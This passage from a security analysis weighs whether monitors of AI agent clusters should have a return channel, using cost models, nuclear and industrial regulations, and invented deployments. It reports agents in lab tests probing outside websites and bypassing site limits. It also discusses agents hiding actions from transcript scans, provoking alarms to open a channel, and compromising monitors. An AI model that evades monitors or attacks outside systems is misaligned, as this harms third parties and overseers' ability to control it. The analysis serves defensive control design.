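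But they don't refute it, because agents that hid their actions well enough to fool a transcript scan would not be on the list. The companies' later discoveries also depended on where they looked. Diario TI reports that Transluce, a research organisation, found agents probing three more websites for weaknesses in May and June. Transluce saw no sign that the probes had succeeded, and tied only two of the three to agents it attributed to OpenAI.

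Unlike the cases of compromised monitoring tools, Anthropic's first review includes a denominator. It found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a laboratory running 1,000 sessions a day would have nearly eight incidents a year. But the rate is a poor estimate of how often harmful episodes happen elsewhere, because the transcripts came from tests that told models to attack things, one incident covered four separate runs, and the review missed a batch. The rate also can't be used to estimate q, because none of the attacks passed through a monitor's return channel.

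Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That makes another accident of this kind less likely, whatever link the monitor uses. It also makes the laboratory's remaining connections matter more, because agents without web access have fewer other things to exploit.

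### Testing the channel again for every new model

An operator can get better evidence than these incidents provide by repeating the staged attacks under both arrangements, with the old agents and the new ones, and checking whether the difference between d₁ and d₂ is growing. The new agents should know as much about the monitor as they would in real use, since otherwise the test can't show whether they learn from its questions.

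To estimate the risk, the operator can repeat the tests that start with full control of the monitor, using the new model as the attacker. When the attacker failed in all 30 earlier tests, the estimate of q was 0.14%. If the new model succeeded in 4 of 30, the same method would give 0.71%, which is below the reworked example's break-even of 0.85%, so the channel would still pass. If it succeeded in 6, the estimate would be 0.99%, and the channel would fail.

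Even the 0.71% is probably too low, because it assumes the monitor is no easier to take over now than during its 20 years without a known takeover, when weaker agents wrote the transcripts. The operator should also test how often the new agents can deceive or crash the monitor through telemetry alone, and adjust that part of the estimate.

The same problem affects any clean record. Three years of safe operation with older agents is weak evidence about how safe a channel will be with a model installed last week. If a laboratory changes models twice a year, it gets only half a channel-year of experience with each one, far less than the rule of three requires. Evidence about outside intruders carries over better, because a new model doesn't make them more skilled unless they can use it too.

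The operator should therefore approve a return channel only for particular agents, and let that approval lapse when a much more capable model arrives. Until the new tests are complete, the laboratory can close the wider channel and keep only the stop line, since misusing it can at worst cause a halt. Because all five incidents in the table began as tests, the new tests should run on a copy of the cluster with no connection to the internet or the company's other systems.

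## How the stakes of a deployment change the comparison

The same agents could run a shop's help desk and adjust the pumps in a chemical plant, with the same kind of monitor watching both. A return channel might be equally likely to let an intruder in at either site, but the plant has more at stake. "Stakes" can mean the size of a possible loss, whether anyone can undo it, or who bears it. The inequality accounts for size directly, but it accounts for the other two only if the operator takes care to include them in M, the loss from a compromise through the channel, and L, the loss from each harmful episode.

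### When the loss is $10 billion

In the baseline example, M is $200 million and the channel breaks even at a 0.4% yearly chance of compromise. If M is $10 billion and nothing else changes, the same net gain of $0.8 million a year gives a break-even chance of 0.008%, or one compromise every 12,500 years. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 37,500 channel-years without a compromise to show that the risk is that low. If 100 plants each had one such channel, that would take 375 years, and both the channels and the attackers would have changed by then.

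The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that nothing else changes. If a compromise near dangerous equipment can cost $10 billion, an unnoticed mistake by the agents there can presumably be very expensive too. If L also rises fiftyfold, from $5 million to $250 million, the extra detections are worth $45 million a year and break-even is 0.45%, slightly higher than in the baseline. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for isolation only if M grows faster than L.

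In the extreme case, the agents and an intruder could cause exactly the same disaster, so L equals M. If the running cost is negligible, the channel is worth adding when

q < a·r·(d₂ − d₁).

The size of the disaster no longer affects the comparison. With the baseline's values for *r* and the gain in coverage, the right-hand side is 0.09*a*, so the channel must be less than about one-eleventh as likely to cause the disaster as the agents are when nobody intervenes. But *a* is now about as hard to estimate as *q*, because both describe events that may never have happened. Comparing the worst outcomes doesn't help, since the disaster is possible with or without the channel.

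### Losses that nobody can undo

Staff can restart a halted cluster and restore a deleted database from a backup, so M for these failures is the cost of the repair and the delay. They can't take back a stolen model, so M includes the losses in later years too. If a rival's copy would cost the laboratory $20 million a year for ten years, M is about $200 million. An operator who counted only the first year would calculate a break-even of 4% instead of 0.4%.

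Permanent harm also makes early detection less useful. In an earlier example, catching a compromise early reduced its cost from $200 million to $50 million. Catching a thief an hour after the model was stolen may reduce the cost very little. The same applies to the harmful episodes the channel is meant to catch. If the damage becomes permanent after ten minutes, r is close to zero for any slower response, however many questions the analysts can ask.

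The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) suggests that operators consider how long they could go without a purchased item or service before the harm becomes irreversible. This deadline can help them set targets for detection and response.

A large enough loss may also put the operator out of business. Expected loss is a sensible guide for an operator who can average good and bad years, but one with $150 million in assets would not survive a $200 million loss. Such an operator might reasonably prefer a certain cost of $0.4 million a year to a 0.2% yearly chance of losing $200 million, although the averages are equal. A crude way to allow for this is to set M higher than the dollar loss. If the operator doubles M to $400 million, break-even falls to 0.2%, which equals q for the baseline channel, so the channel is no longer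 clearly worth adding.

### Losses that fall on other people

A company can lose roughly no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 million runs a system whose compromise would cost $10 billion, and q is 0.05%. The company's own average loss from the channel is $0.25 million a year and its gain is $0.8 million, so by its own accounts it should go ahead. But the average loss to everyone combined is $5 million a year, so even if the company's figures are honest, the channel can leave people as a whole $4.2 million a year worse off.

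The distortion can also lead operators to isolate too much. The July attack by OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests. If outsiders bear $4 million of each $5 million loss in the baseline example and the operator ignores their share, the extra detections seem to be worth only $0.18 million a year. Break-even then falls to 0.04%, and the operator refuses a channel that would have been worth having once everyone's losses were counted.

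A business case should therefore include everyone's losses in both L and M. Even then, the people harmed by a compromise may gain nothing from the extra detections. Whether it is fair to make them bear that risk is a separate question from the calculation.

### Why nuclear regulators prefer a rule

Suppose a regulator asked a power company to show that q was below 0.008%. The company couldn't gather enough data, so it would have to rely mostly on its own judgement. It would also want the connection, while others would bear part of the worst consequences. An inspector could check where the cables go, but not whether the company's estimate was right.

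NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 covers cyber security at American power reactors. In the February 2022 draft of its first revision, NRC describes how an operator can trace every connection into and out of an important device to where it ends. If nobody can walk the whole route, the operator can test it electronically, for example with a digital voltmeter.

The draft describes an acceptable design with five concentric security levels. Level 4, the most protected, holds the digital devices that perform safety and security functions, along with any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Data may flow only one way, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Where a design needs one-way flow, NRC prefers hardware such as a diode to enforce it.

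Each function's level depends on what would happen to the plant if a cyber attack impaired that function, and a system takes the level of its most important function. The grading therefore uses something like M and leaves out q. This avoids relying on an estimate of q that nobody can defend, but it sometimes rules out a connection that would have done more good than harm.

The rule has some flexibility. NRC's regulatory guides describe methods its staff will accept, but a company can propose another if it can justify it. The draft also allows exceptions when a lower-level device needs to start communicating with a higher-level one, as long as the operator supplies a full justification and a security risk analysis. These exceptions presumably mostly concern the lower levels, since data may only flow outwards across the top two boundaries. Gavrilas, in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance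 of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, told the commissioners that NRC staff had published the final revision on 3 February 2023.

The NRC does not consider a diode enough. According to the draft, an attacker can get around one through the supply chain, portable media, a wireless connection or physical presence at the plant. Before updating devices behind the diode, the operator must check that the updates contain no known malware and that nobody has altered them in transit.

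The draft also allows systems at the same level to communicate with each other. A monitor that needs to send commands could therefore sit inside the protected level, with the same protection as the equipment, while other analysts receive telemetry outside. The AI laboratory could similarly put two analysts and a few machines inside the cluster's secure area and leave everyone else on the receiving side of the diode. But the machines inside would still have to read hostile transcripts, and an agent that took one over would already be on the protected side.

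### NRC's newer guide

The March 2026 guide applies to plants licensed under an alternative set of rules that covers other reactor technologies as well as light-water reactors. It relies more on analysis of each plant. Operators have to protect digital systems in proportion to the consequences of an attack, which include a release of radiation above a set dose outside the plant and the loss of functions needed for physical security. If analysis shows that no cyber attack on a given design could have those consequences, the operator's cyber security plan only has to document that analysis. NRC writes that operators "may" use data diodes.

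The guide comes close to addressing return channels when it discusses security operations centres, which monitor a plant's computers continuously and may respond to attacks automatically. NRC sees a benefit in better detection and response, but notes that the operator may need to analyse whether the centre's interactions with the systems it monitors open a path for attackers. The guide sets no general limit on those interactions, so which ones are acceptable depends on the plant. That may change, because NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026) proposed a revision of the guide for public comment in June.

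Case-by-case analysis makes sense partly because safeguards differ. NRC uses the term *independent protection layer* for a safeguard that doesn't rely on digital systems, such as a pressure safety valve. The valve opens no matter what the agents or an intruder do, so it lowers both L and M. A digital rule that rejects dangerous commands also lowers L, but an intruder with a wide return channel might switch it off, leaving M high. Isolation is most valuable where safety depends on digital controls that an intruder could reach through the return channel.

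### Outbound flows and hardware

NCSC's guidance covers a much wider range of industrial sites, and it describes its recommendations as goals, not minimum requirements. NCSC wants operators to let data flow only outwards where possible. The simplest way to do this is to use UDP with network rules that block all incoming traffic, which is stricter than only requiring connections to be opened from the inside.

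NCSC suggests that operators consider hardware controls such as diodes for "high-threat or high-risk environments". The phrase covers the adversary as well as the size of the loss. A laboratory whose compromise would cost only a few million dollars might still need a diode if a capable intelligence service wanted its model, although it might not need one if judged by consequences alone.

NCSC also accepts that regulators in some industries restrict the choice of controls. If an operator thinks the official standard is too weak, NCSC advises adding compensating controls, including hardware that enforces the direction of flow.

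### Australia's advice on AI tests

The closest official advice on AI tests is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026. It is for organisations that test the cyber security capabilities of AI models and agents, or test them for use in cyber defence. It focuses on tests in which the AI can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with the model's safeguards reduced or switched off. It does not cover the security of production environments.

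The directorate warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. It treats monitoring as part of the *testing harness*, its name for the controls, tools and infrastructure that an organisation uses to run, restrict and observe a test. Its key actions for organisations include working out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access, and issuing short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also says organisations should test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test.

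Diodes and one-way links do not appear in the statement of purpose or the key actions. An operator can keep strict isolation and still follow the advice on shutdown, provided the cluster's own staff control the switch.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations using agents for cyber defence isolate them, monitor them continuously and give them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. More autonomy will probably raise L, so an operator who follows this advice should repeat the comparison at each increase.

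### Four deployments in numbers

The table applies the inequality to four invented deployments. Each column considers the widest return channel that seems defensible there.

| | Customer-service assistant | Internal coding agents | Cyber tests with reduced safeguards | AI in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return channel | Full two-way connection | Brokered session | Fixed menu of requests | Stop line |
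| Harmful episodes a year, a | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Loss from each, L | $5,000 | $300,000 | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Share that timely detection avoids, r | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Extra coverage, d₂ − d₁ | 10 points | 10 points | 12 points | 3 points |
| Running cost a year, K | $20,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss from a compromise, M | $1 million | $15 million | $200 million | $5 million |
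| Break-even probability, q* | 3% | 1% | 0.31% | 2% |

A real operator would first need to estimate coverage, but the 2026 incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are little help. They describe harmful episodes that got through but omit how many the monitors caught in time, and no one can calculate coverage without that number.

#### A customer-service assistant

The most likely adversary is a fraudster, who may write to the assistant as a customer or break in through another company's software. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds another supplier's scheduling component without properly checking its privileges. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent's access to accounts, because the agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker then moves on to the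 agents that handle billing and refunds.

Staff can respond by ending the conversation, passing the customer to a person or reversing a refund, though they can't recall personal data that has leaked. The assistant already exchanges messages with the public and an intruder has other ways in, so a diode would add little protection and q may well be below 3%.

A full two-way connection is therefore defensible, but the monitor's account shouldn't have access to billing or refunds. Otherwise, the operator would make the same mistake with a security product that it made with the scheduling component.

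#### Internal coding agents

These agents write and run software inside a company. They may act against their instructions, or an outsider may plant instructions in a code library that the agents read. Analysts can freeze a session, revoke its credentials or reject the code before it reaches customers. Most of the damage is reversible until the code reaches customers.

A brokered session on the machines that run the agents is a reasonable limit. It lets analysts investigate odd behaviour that a menu would not cover, and they can reject code through the company's ordinary review. The session should not carry credentials for the system that releases software. If it did, an intruder could ship a backdoor to every customer, as the attackers did with Orion, and most of the loss would fall on those customers. With M at $1 billion, break-even would drop from 1% to 0.015%.

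#### Cyber tests with reduced safeguards

The agents are the most likely adversary here, and the test is meant to measure how well they can break into systems. A state that wants to steal the model is another possible adversary. Much of the harm from an escape would fall on outside companies, so the laboratory should count their losses as well as its own.

Stopping a test does little harm, so the analysts can ask for a halt on fairly weak evidence, which would be unacceptable in a service with customers waiting. The laboratory can justify a stop line and a short menu of requests that only add recording or restrictions. A brokered session is harder to justify with agents this capable. If tests with the current model don't support an estimate of q below 0.31%, the laboratory should drop the menu and keep only the stop line.

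#### An AI system connected to safety-critical equipment

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so using one to control pumps in a chemical plant would go against their advice. If the operator does it anyway, state-backed intrusion is a serious possibility. NCSC warns that state-backed groups are targeting critical infrastructure and that hacktivists attack exposed industrial systems when they find them. A bad command sent by mistake from the monitoring room could also harm people.

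The feasible response is to disconnect the AI and return control to conventional equipment or plant staff. The stop line should therefore cut off the AI's commands but leave the pumps running.

If the plant can keep operating safely without the AI, the loss from a malicious halt is some production, valued at $5 million in the table. Similarly, for reactors, NRC does not count it as an adverse impact when a compromise makes a safety system shut down as designed, provided this does not result in sabotage that releases radiation.

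If the equipment becomes dangerous when the AI disconnects, an attacker could use the stop line to cause harm. With M at $1 billion, the line's break-even chance of compromise falls from 2% to 0.01% a year. A channel that let the monitoring room change the AI's settings would be worse. Even if it added ten points of coverage for $0.1 million a year, an M of $10 billion would put break-even at 0.004%, or one compromise in 25,000 years. In that plant, the monitoring room should send nothing over the network. Analysts who see a problem can phone the control room, where staff can check the equipment before they touch the switch.

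## Opening the return channel only during an incident

The comparisons so far treat a return channel as either open all year or absent. An operator could instead keep strict isolation by default and open the channel only when the analysts suspect an incident.

There is a good case for opening the return channel only during an incident. In an earlier example, one agent session in 1,000 was harmful, so a request for a random record would nearly always return a harmless one. Once the telemetry indicates a 50% chance that a particular session is harmful, a request for its record is 500 times as likely to uncover harm as a random request. The analysts could ask their most useful questions, and nobody could misuse the channel while it was closed. The agents would see few requests to learn from. The analysts would also have to keep their one-way monitoring in good order, because they would rely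 on it to decide when to open the channel.

Suspicion also makes it more dangerous for analysts to question the agent. If a session is 500 times as likely to be harmful, the agent that sees their questions is much more likely to be hostile.

An emergency channel also opens too late for some evidence. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that many of its customers lack records specific to AI, such as prompt logs, traces of agents' decisions and model version histories. If nobody collected these before the incident, analysts can't retrieve them once the channel opens. An always-open channel would have let the analysts turn on the missing logs earlier.

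### Twenty hours a year

If the channel is open for 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year, it is open 0.23% of the time. Keeping it closed for the rest of the year removes 99.8% of the risk only if every hour is equally dangerous.

If a normal hour carries one unit of risk and an hour during an incident carries 500, an always-open channel accumulates 8,740 units in normal hours and 10,000 during incidents, or 18,740 in total. The emergency channel avoids only the 8,740, so it removes about 47% of the risk.

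More generally, if the channel is open for *h* hours and each of them is *k* times as dangerous as a normal hour, the share of the risk removed is

(8,760 − h) ÷ (8,760 − h + k·h).

| Danger of an incident hour, relative to a normal hour (k) | Risk removed by a 20-hour limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 500 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 8% |

Engineers would struggle to estimate *k* directly. They may find it easier to estimate the share of an always-open channel's misuse that would happen outside incidents, which is the share of the risk removed by opening the channel only during incidents. Setting *k* at 500 means assuming that slightly more than half of the misuse would happen in those 20 hours.

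The answer will probably still be too optimistic, because an intruder who takes over the monitoring room while the channel is closed can wait, possibly for months, until somebody opens it. The delay gives staff more time to notice the intruder, but they may not.

In the baseline example, an always-open channel had a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $200 million compromise. An emergency channel that removes 47% of that risk saves about $0.19 million a year. Each percentage point of coverage is worth $0.06 million a year, so the emergency channel is better only if it gives up no more than about three of the 15 points that the always-open channel adds. It would miss any episode that analysts could recognise only by asking about something that had not looked suspicious.

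The always-open channel failed the comparison when one-way coverage was 80%, and an emergency channel narrowly fails too. Even if it kept all five extra percentage points of coverage, it would gain $0.3 million a year but add $0.31 million in risk and running costs.

### Provoked incidents and hurried staff

An adversary who knows about the emergency rule can try to trigger it. Agents can do something odd enough to alarm the analysts. An intruder who controls the monitor can display a false alarm without the agents' help, and can get a network path to the cluster by persuading staff that they urgently need one.

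With *k* at 500, about 17.5 hours of provoked openings would cancel the whole benefit of keeping the channel closed for the rest of the year (8,740 ÷ 500 ≈ 17.5). If each opening lasts four hours, five provoked incidents are enough. This assumes that a provoked hour is only as dangerous as any other incident hour, but it is probably more dangerous because the adversary chose the moment.

Human intruders already closely watch how defenders respond. According to a joint advisory from the FBI and agencies in several countries, the criminal group Scattered Spider targets large companies and their contracted IT help desks. Anvilogic's *CISA, FBI, and Allies Release July 2025 Update on Scattered Spider’s Attack* quotes the advisory's finding that the group often searches a victim's chat and email for discussion of the intrusion and the response. Its members have sometimes joined incident-response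 calls. An intruder on such a call could argue for opening the channel or learn when it will open.

Staff who hastily open the channel for an hour may keep finding reasons to extend it. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) observe that recovery usually took a day or two when the previous edition appeared in 2012, but now often takes weeks or months. If incidents last a total of two weeks a year and each hour is 500 times as dangerous as a normal hour, opening the channel only during incidents removes just 5% of the risk of keeping it open all year. The danger would probably fall as the response went on, but staff can't be sure when the adversary has gone.

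Few organisations seem to have practised even the simpler step of stopping an AI system. *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (Norton, 2026) reports a poll of more than 3,500 professionals by ISACA, an IT security and audit association. More than half did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 12% said that it regularly tested its shutdown or override procedures. An organisation that has never rehearsed a halt is unlikely to open a return channel safely in an emergency.

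### Official advice on isolation and access

NCSC recommends almost the opposite of an emergency opening. It asks operators of industrial plant to prepare an isolation plan, which sets out how they will cut the plant off from outside influences when a threat grows or a connected system is compromised. There are three main strategies:

- On a site with few internal barriers, staff disconnect everything external, either physically or by changing network rules on a secure, up-to-date device.
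- On a site with better controls, staff cut only the affected services and routes.
- On a site with hardware that enforces the direction of data flow, staff may be able to cut the other connections and keep the protected flows running. NCSC's example is a diode that carries telemetry and logs out of the plant.

The third strategy lets the operator keep monitoring the plant during the compromise without giving the intruder another way in. NCSC adds that staff may temporarily need to run extra checks that incoming data fall within expected ranges.

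NCSC is mainly concerned with outside influences reaching a plant, whereas the laboratory's adversary may be the agents already inside the AI cluster. The plan suits both cases, because cutting the cluster's other connections also confines the agents.

NCSC recommends *just-in-time access*, which means enabling a connection only when somebody needs it, and says this significantly reduces an attacker's window of opportunity. Supporters of an emergency channel could cite this advice. It is sound for a connection the operator needs anyway, such as a supplier's maintenance link, but it doesn't establish whether to add a new one. NCSC's example of applying the idea during an incident is an operator *withdrawing* a compromised supplier's access while other suppliers stay connected.

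NCSC also says that operators should use break-glass access only in emergencies, not as a standard method of remote access. It has safety incidents in mind, which is a narrower purpose than letting analysts look into whatever interests them. Any attempt to use a break-glass account should trigger the highest-priority alarm in the security operations centre. The laboratory's nearest equivalent is the monitoring room, which may itself be compromised, so the alarm should also reach someone elsewhere.

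SP 800-61 revision 3 (Nelson and colleagues), the current edition of the incident-response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is less prescriptive. It advises organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate thoroughly. Some organisations redirect an attacker into a sandbox to gather more evidence. The guidance warns that delaying containment in this way can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems, and says that responders should consult their legal department first.

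NIST no longer tries to describe the technical steps of incident response in a single document, because they change too often and differ too much between organisations. Its guidance therefore neither recommends nor rules out an emergency return channel. The Australian government's *Managing cyber security incidents* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) allows an organisation to let an intrusion continue for a short period in limited circumstances, after taking legal advice and consulting the system's owners.

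The reasons both documents give for watching an intruder don't justify opening a return channel, because analysts can keep watching through the diode. The intruder will also learn less from silence than from a sudden series of requests.

### Four responses to one alarm

Suppose the telemetry shows that an agent has written an unfamiliar program and is trying to reach other machines. The analysts want to know what the program does and where else it is running. They could respond in four ways.

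| Response | Evidence saved | Evidence lost or altered | When delay rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system and examine a preserved copy | Memory and disks as they were at the halt | What the agent would have done next, and anything held on outside machines | The system cannot safely stay halted while staff copy and examine it |
| Use a stop line alone | Memory and disks, if the line cuts the network or pauses the machines | Memory, if the line cuts the power | The outage would do serious harm before staff could restore the system |
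| Open a timed physical connection | Live behaviour and answers to follow-up questions | Commands change the machines, and the agents may react | The harm would be complete before staff could reach the switch |
| Open a remote session | The same, even with no analyst on site | The same, and an intruder could erase records remotely | The harm would be complete before staff could approve the session and analysts could act |

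#### A preserved copy

American agencies followed this approach during attacks on Cisco firewalls. CISA's *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, gave them until the end of the next day to submit copies of the memory of their public-facing devices. They had to disconnect any device found to be compromised immediately but leave it switched on. CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* also directed them to run certain commands before copying the memory and to save the results away from the device, preferably on an isolated system. Doing these steps out of order can destroy evidence.

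The laboratory's staff could pause the cluster, copy its memory and disks, and give the copies to the analysts. A terabyte would take hours to cross the $70 diode, so carrying a drive may be quicker. The analysts could search every disk for the program and examine it for as long as they liked. The agents would learn nothing from their search, and the laboratory would not need a return channel.

The copy can still be dangerous to whoever examines it. ASD's ACSC requires organisations to process malicious code in a dedicated environment segregated from other systems. If the copy includes the trained model, that environment also needs as much protection as the cluster. The copy also may not show what the program did elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who search other likely targets only superficially may underestimate an incident and let it continue there.

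#### A stop line alone

The stop line is the fastest response, but the operator should choose carefully what it cuts. Cutting the power erases the computer's working memory, which may hold the only copy of the agent's program. AI Investigations (2026), a small website with playbooks for incidents involving AI agents, recommends cutting the agent's network connection first and then suspending the agent with its memory intact. Its playbook reserves switching off the power for ongoing harm that nothing else can stop. Investigators following it may ask the agent to stop, once and on the record, but must never rely on its compliance.

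Slides from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) recommend that a service with customers waiting isolate and stop only the affected components, while people take over the work those components were doing. This keeps the service running, provided the operator has found every affected component. In the test cluster, where a halt disrupts little, the analysts may as well stop everything.

Halting the system gives the analysts time to make a preserved copy, which removes much of the reason for opening an emergency channel, even though halting it doesn't reveal what happened. The urgency remains if the stop line fails, the program is already running on outside machines, or halting the system is itself dangerous.

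#### A timed physical connection

During an incident, a member of the cluster's staff turns a key that connects a cable from the monitoring room, and a hardware timer disconnects it after 30 minutes. The analysts can question the live system and choose each question based on the last answer. A preserved copy doesn't let them do this for questions about how the agents react. But the analysts' commands also overwrite memory and change files, so investigators may later struggle to distinguish the agents' actions from the analysts'.

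The timer limits the analysts more than it limits a prepared intruder. At one gigabit a second, the cable can carry 225 gigabytes into the cluster in half an hour. An intruder might need only a second to install a backdoor, which would still be there after the timer expired.

It also takes time for someone to reach the switch, and a 15-minute delay was already too long in the earlier example of an agent copying a dataset. The stop line should come first in any case.

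#### A remote session

A remote session lets a specialist investigate from anywhere, which may matter if only the supplier's engineers understand the affected equipment. It is also the easiest of the four responses for an intruder to imitate, because the intruder may have stolen a specialist's password.

The more basic difficulty is how the session opens. If software in the cluster waits all year for a request from the monitoring room, the channel is never really closed. An attacker might exploit that software on any day, so the 0.23% figure understates the exposure. Staff at the cluster can instead connect the cable by hand, but that requires someone on site and removes much of the session's speed advantage.

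A remote session is therefore hard to justify unless harm is under way, stopping the system would be worse, and the people on site can't deal with the problem themselves. Even then, the specialist could watch the telemetry and tell the staff by phone what to type. This is slow, but someone at the cluster can question each command before it runs.

### What an emergency opening would need

An operator who still wants an emergency channel should settle the conditions in advance, when nobody is in a hurry.

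The first is *a trigger that the monitored system cannot control*. This is hard to arrange because almost every alarm responds to something the agents do. One option is to use a completed halt as the trigger. A switch outside the agents' reach suspends the agents and cuts all the cluster's connections except the telemetry diode. The return channel opens only after staff at the cluster have checked that both steps are complete. Agents can still provoke the halt, but they won't be running when the channel opens. Programs they left behind might still be running, so the analysts should reconnect only the machines they need. This trigger isn't available in a plant that can't safely halt its AI.

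The operator should also require approval from two people, at least one of whom works outside the monitoring room. Suppose an intruder could deceive either person 20% of the time. The chance of deceiving both is only 4% if they judge independently, but it may stay at 20% if both rely on the same falsified dashboard. The second person should therefore check the cluster's own screens. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to plan and coordinate their response on trusted systems separate from the compromised one, so that intruders don't learn of it. In the laboratory, those systems should be separate from both the cluster and the monitor, and the two approvers should speak in person or call each other on known numbers.

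A timer should disconnect the cable automatically. It has to be on the cluster's side, where the monitor can't reset it, and any extension should need the same two approvals as the original opening. Short-lived credentials should expire when the timer runs out. A separate machine should record every command so that investigators can tell what the analysts changed.

Finally, staff should *inspect or rebuild the system* before they trust it again. Restarting or updating a machine may not be enough. CISA later reported that FIRESTARTER, malware used in the attacks on Cisco firewalls, could survive both reboots and updates to the device's built-in software, and let intruders return without exploiting the original flaws again. In April 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, told providers to unplug the power supply because an ordinary reboot would not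 remove the malware. Doing this before collecting evidence would have destroyed some of it. Nelson and colleagues say staff may even need to replace the hardware after an attack by a highly sophisticated intruder.

ASD's ACSC says that before an organisation concludes that intruders have gone, it should consider whether it has found how they got in and how far they spread, closed every unauthorised path, dealt with compromised credentials, and rebuilt the system or otherwise shown that it is trustworthy. It should also have searched for continuing activity and found no sign of it. The laboratory would have to apply these tests to both the monitoring room and the cluster, because the channel connected them.

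A real compromise would require much of this work anyway, but a false alarm would not. In the baseline example, an emergency channel that kept all 15 extra points of coverage would produce a net gain of about $0.59 million a year. If inspection, rebuilding and lost time cost $150,000 after each opening, four false alarms a year would cost $0.6 million and wipe out that gain.
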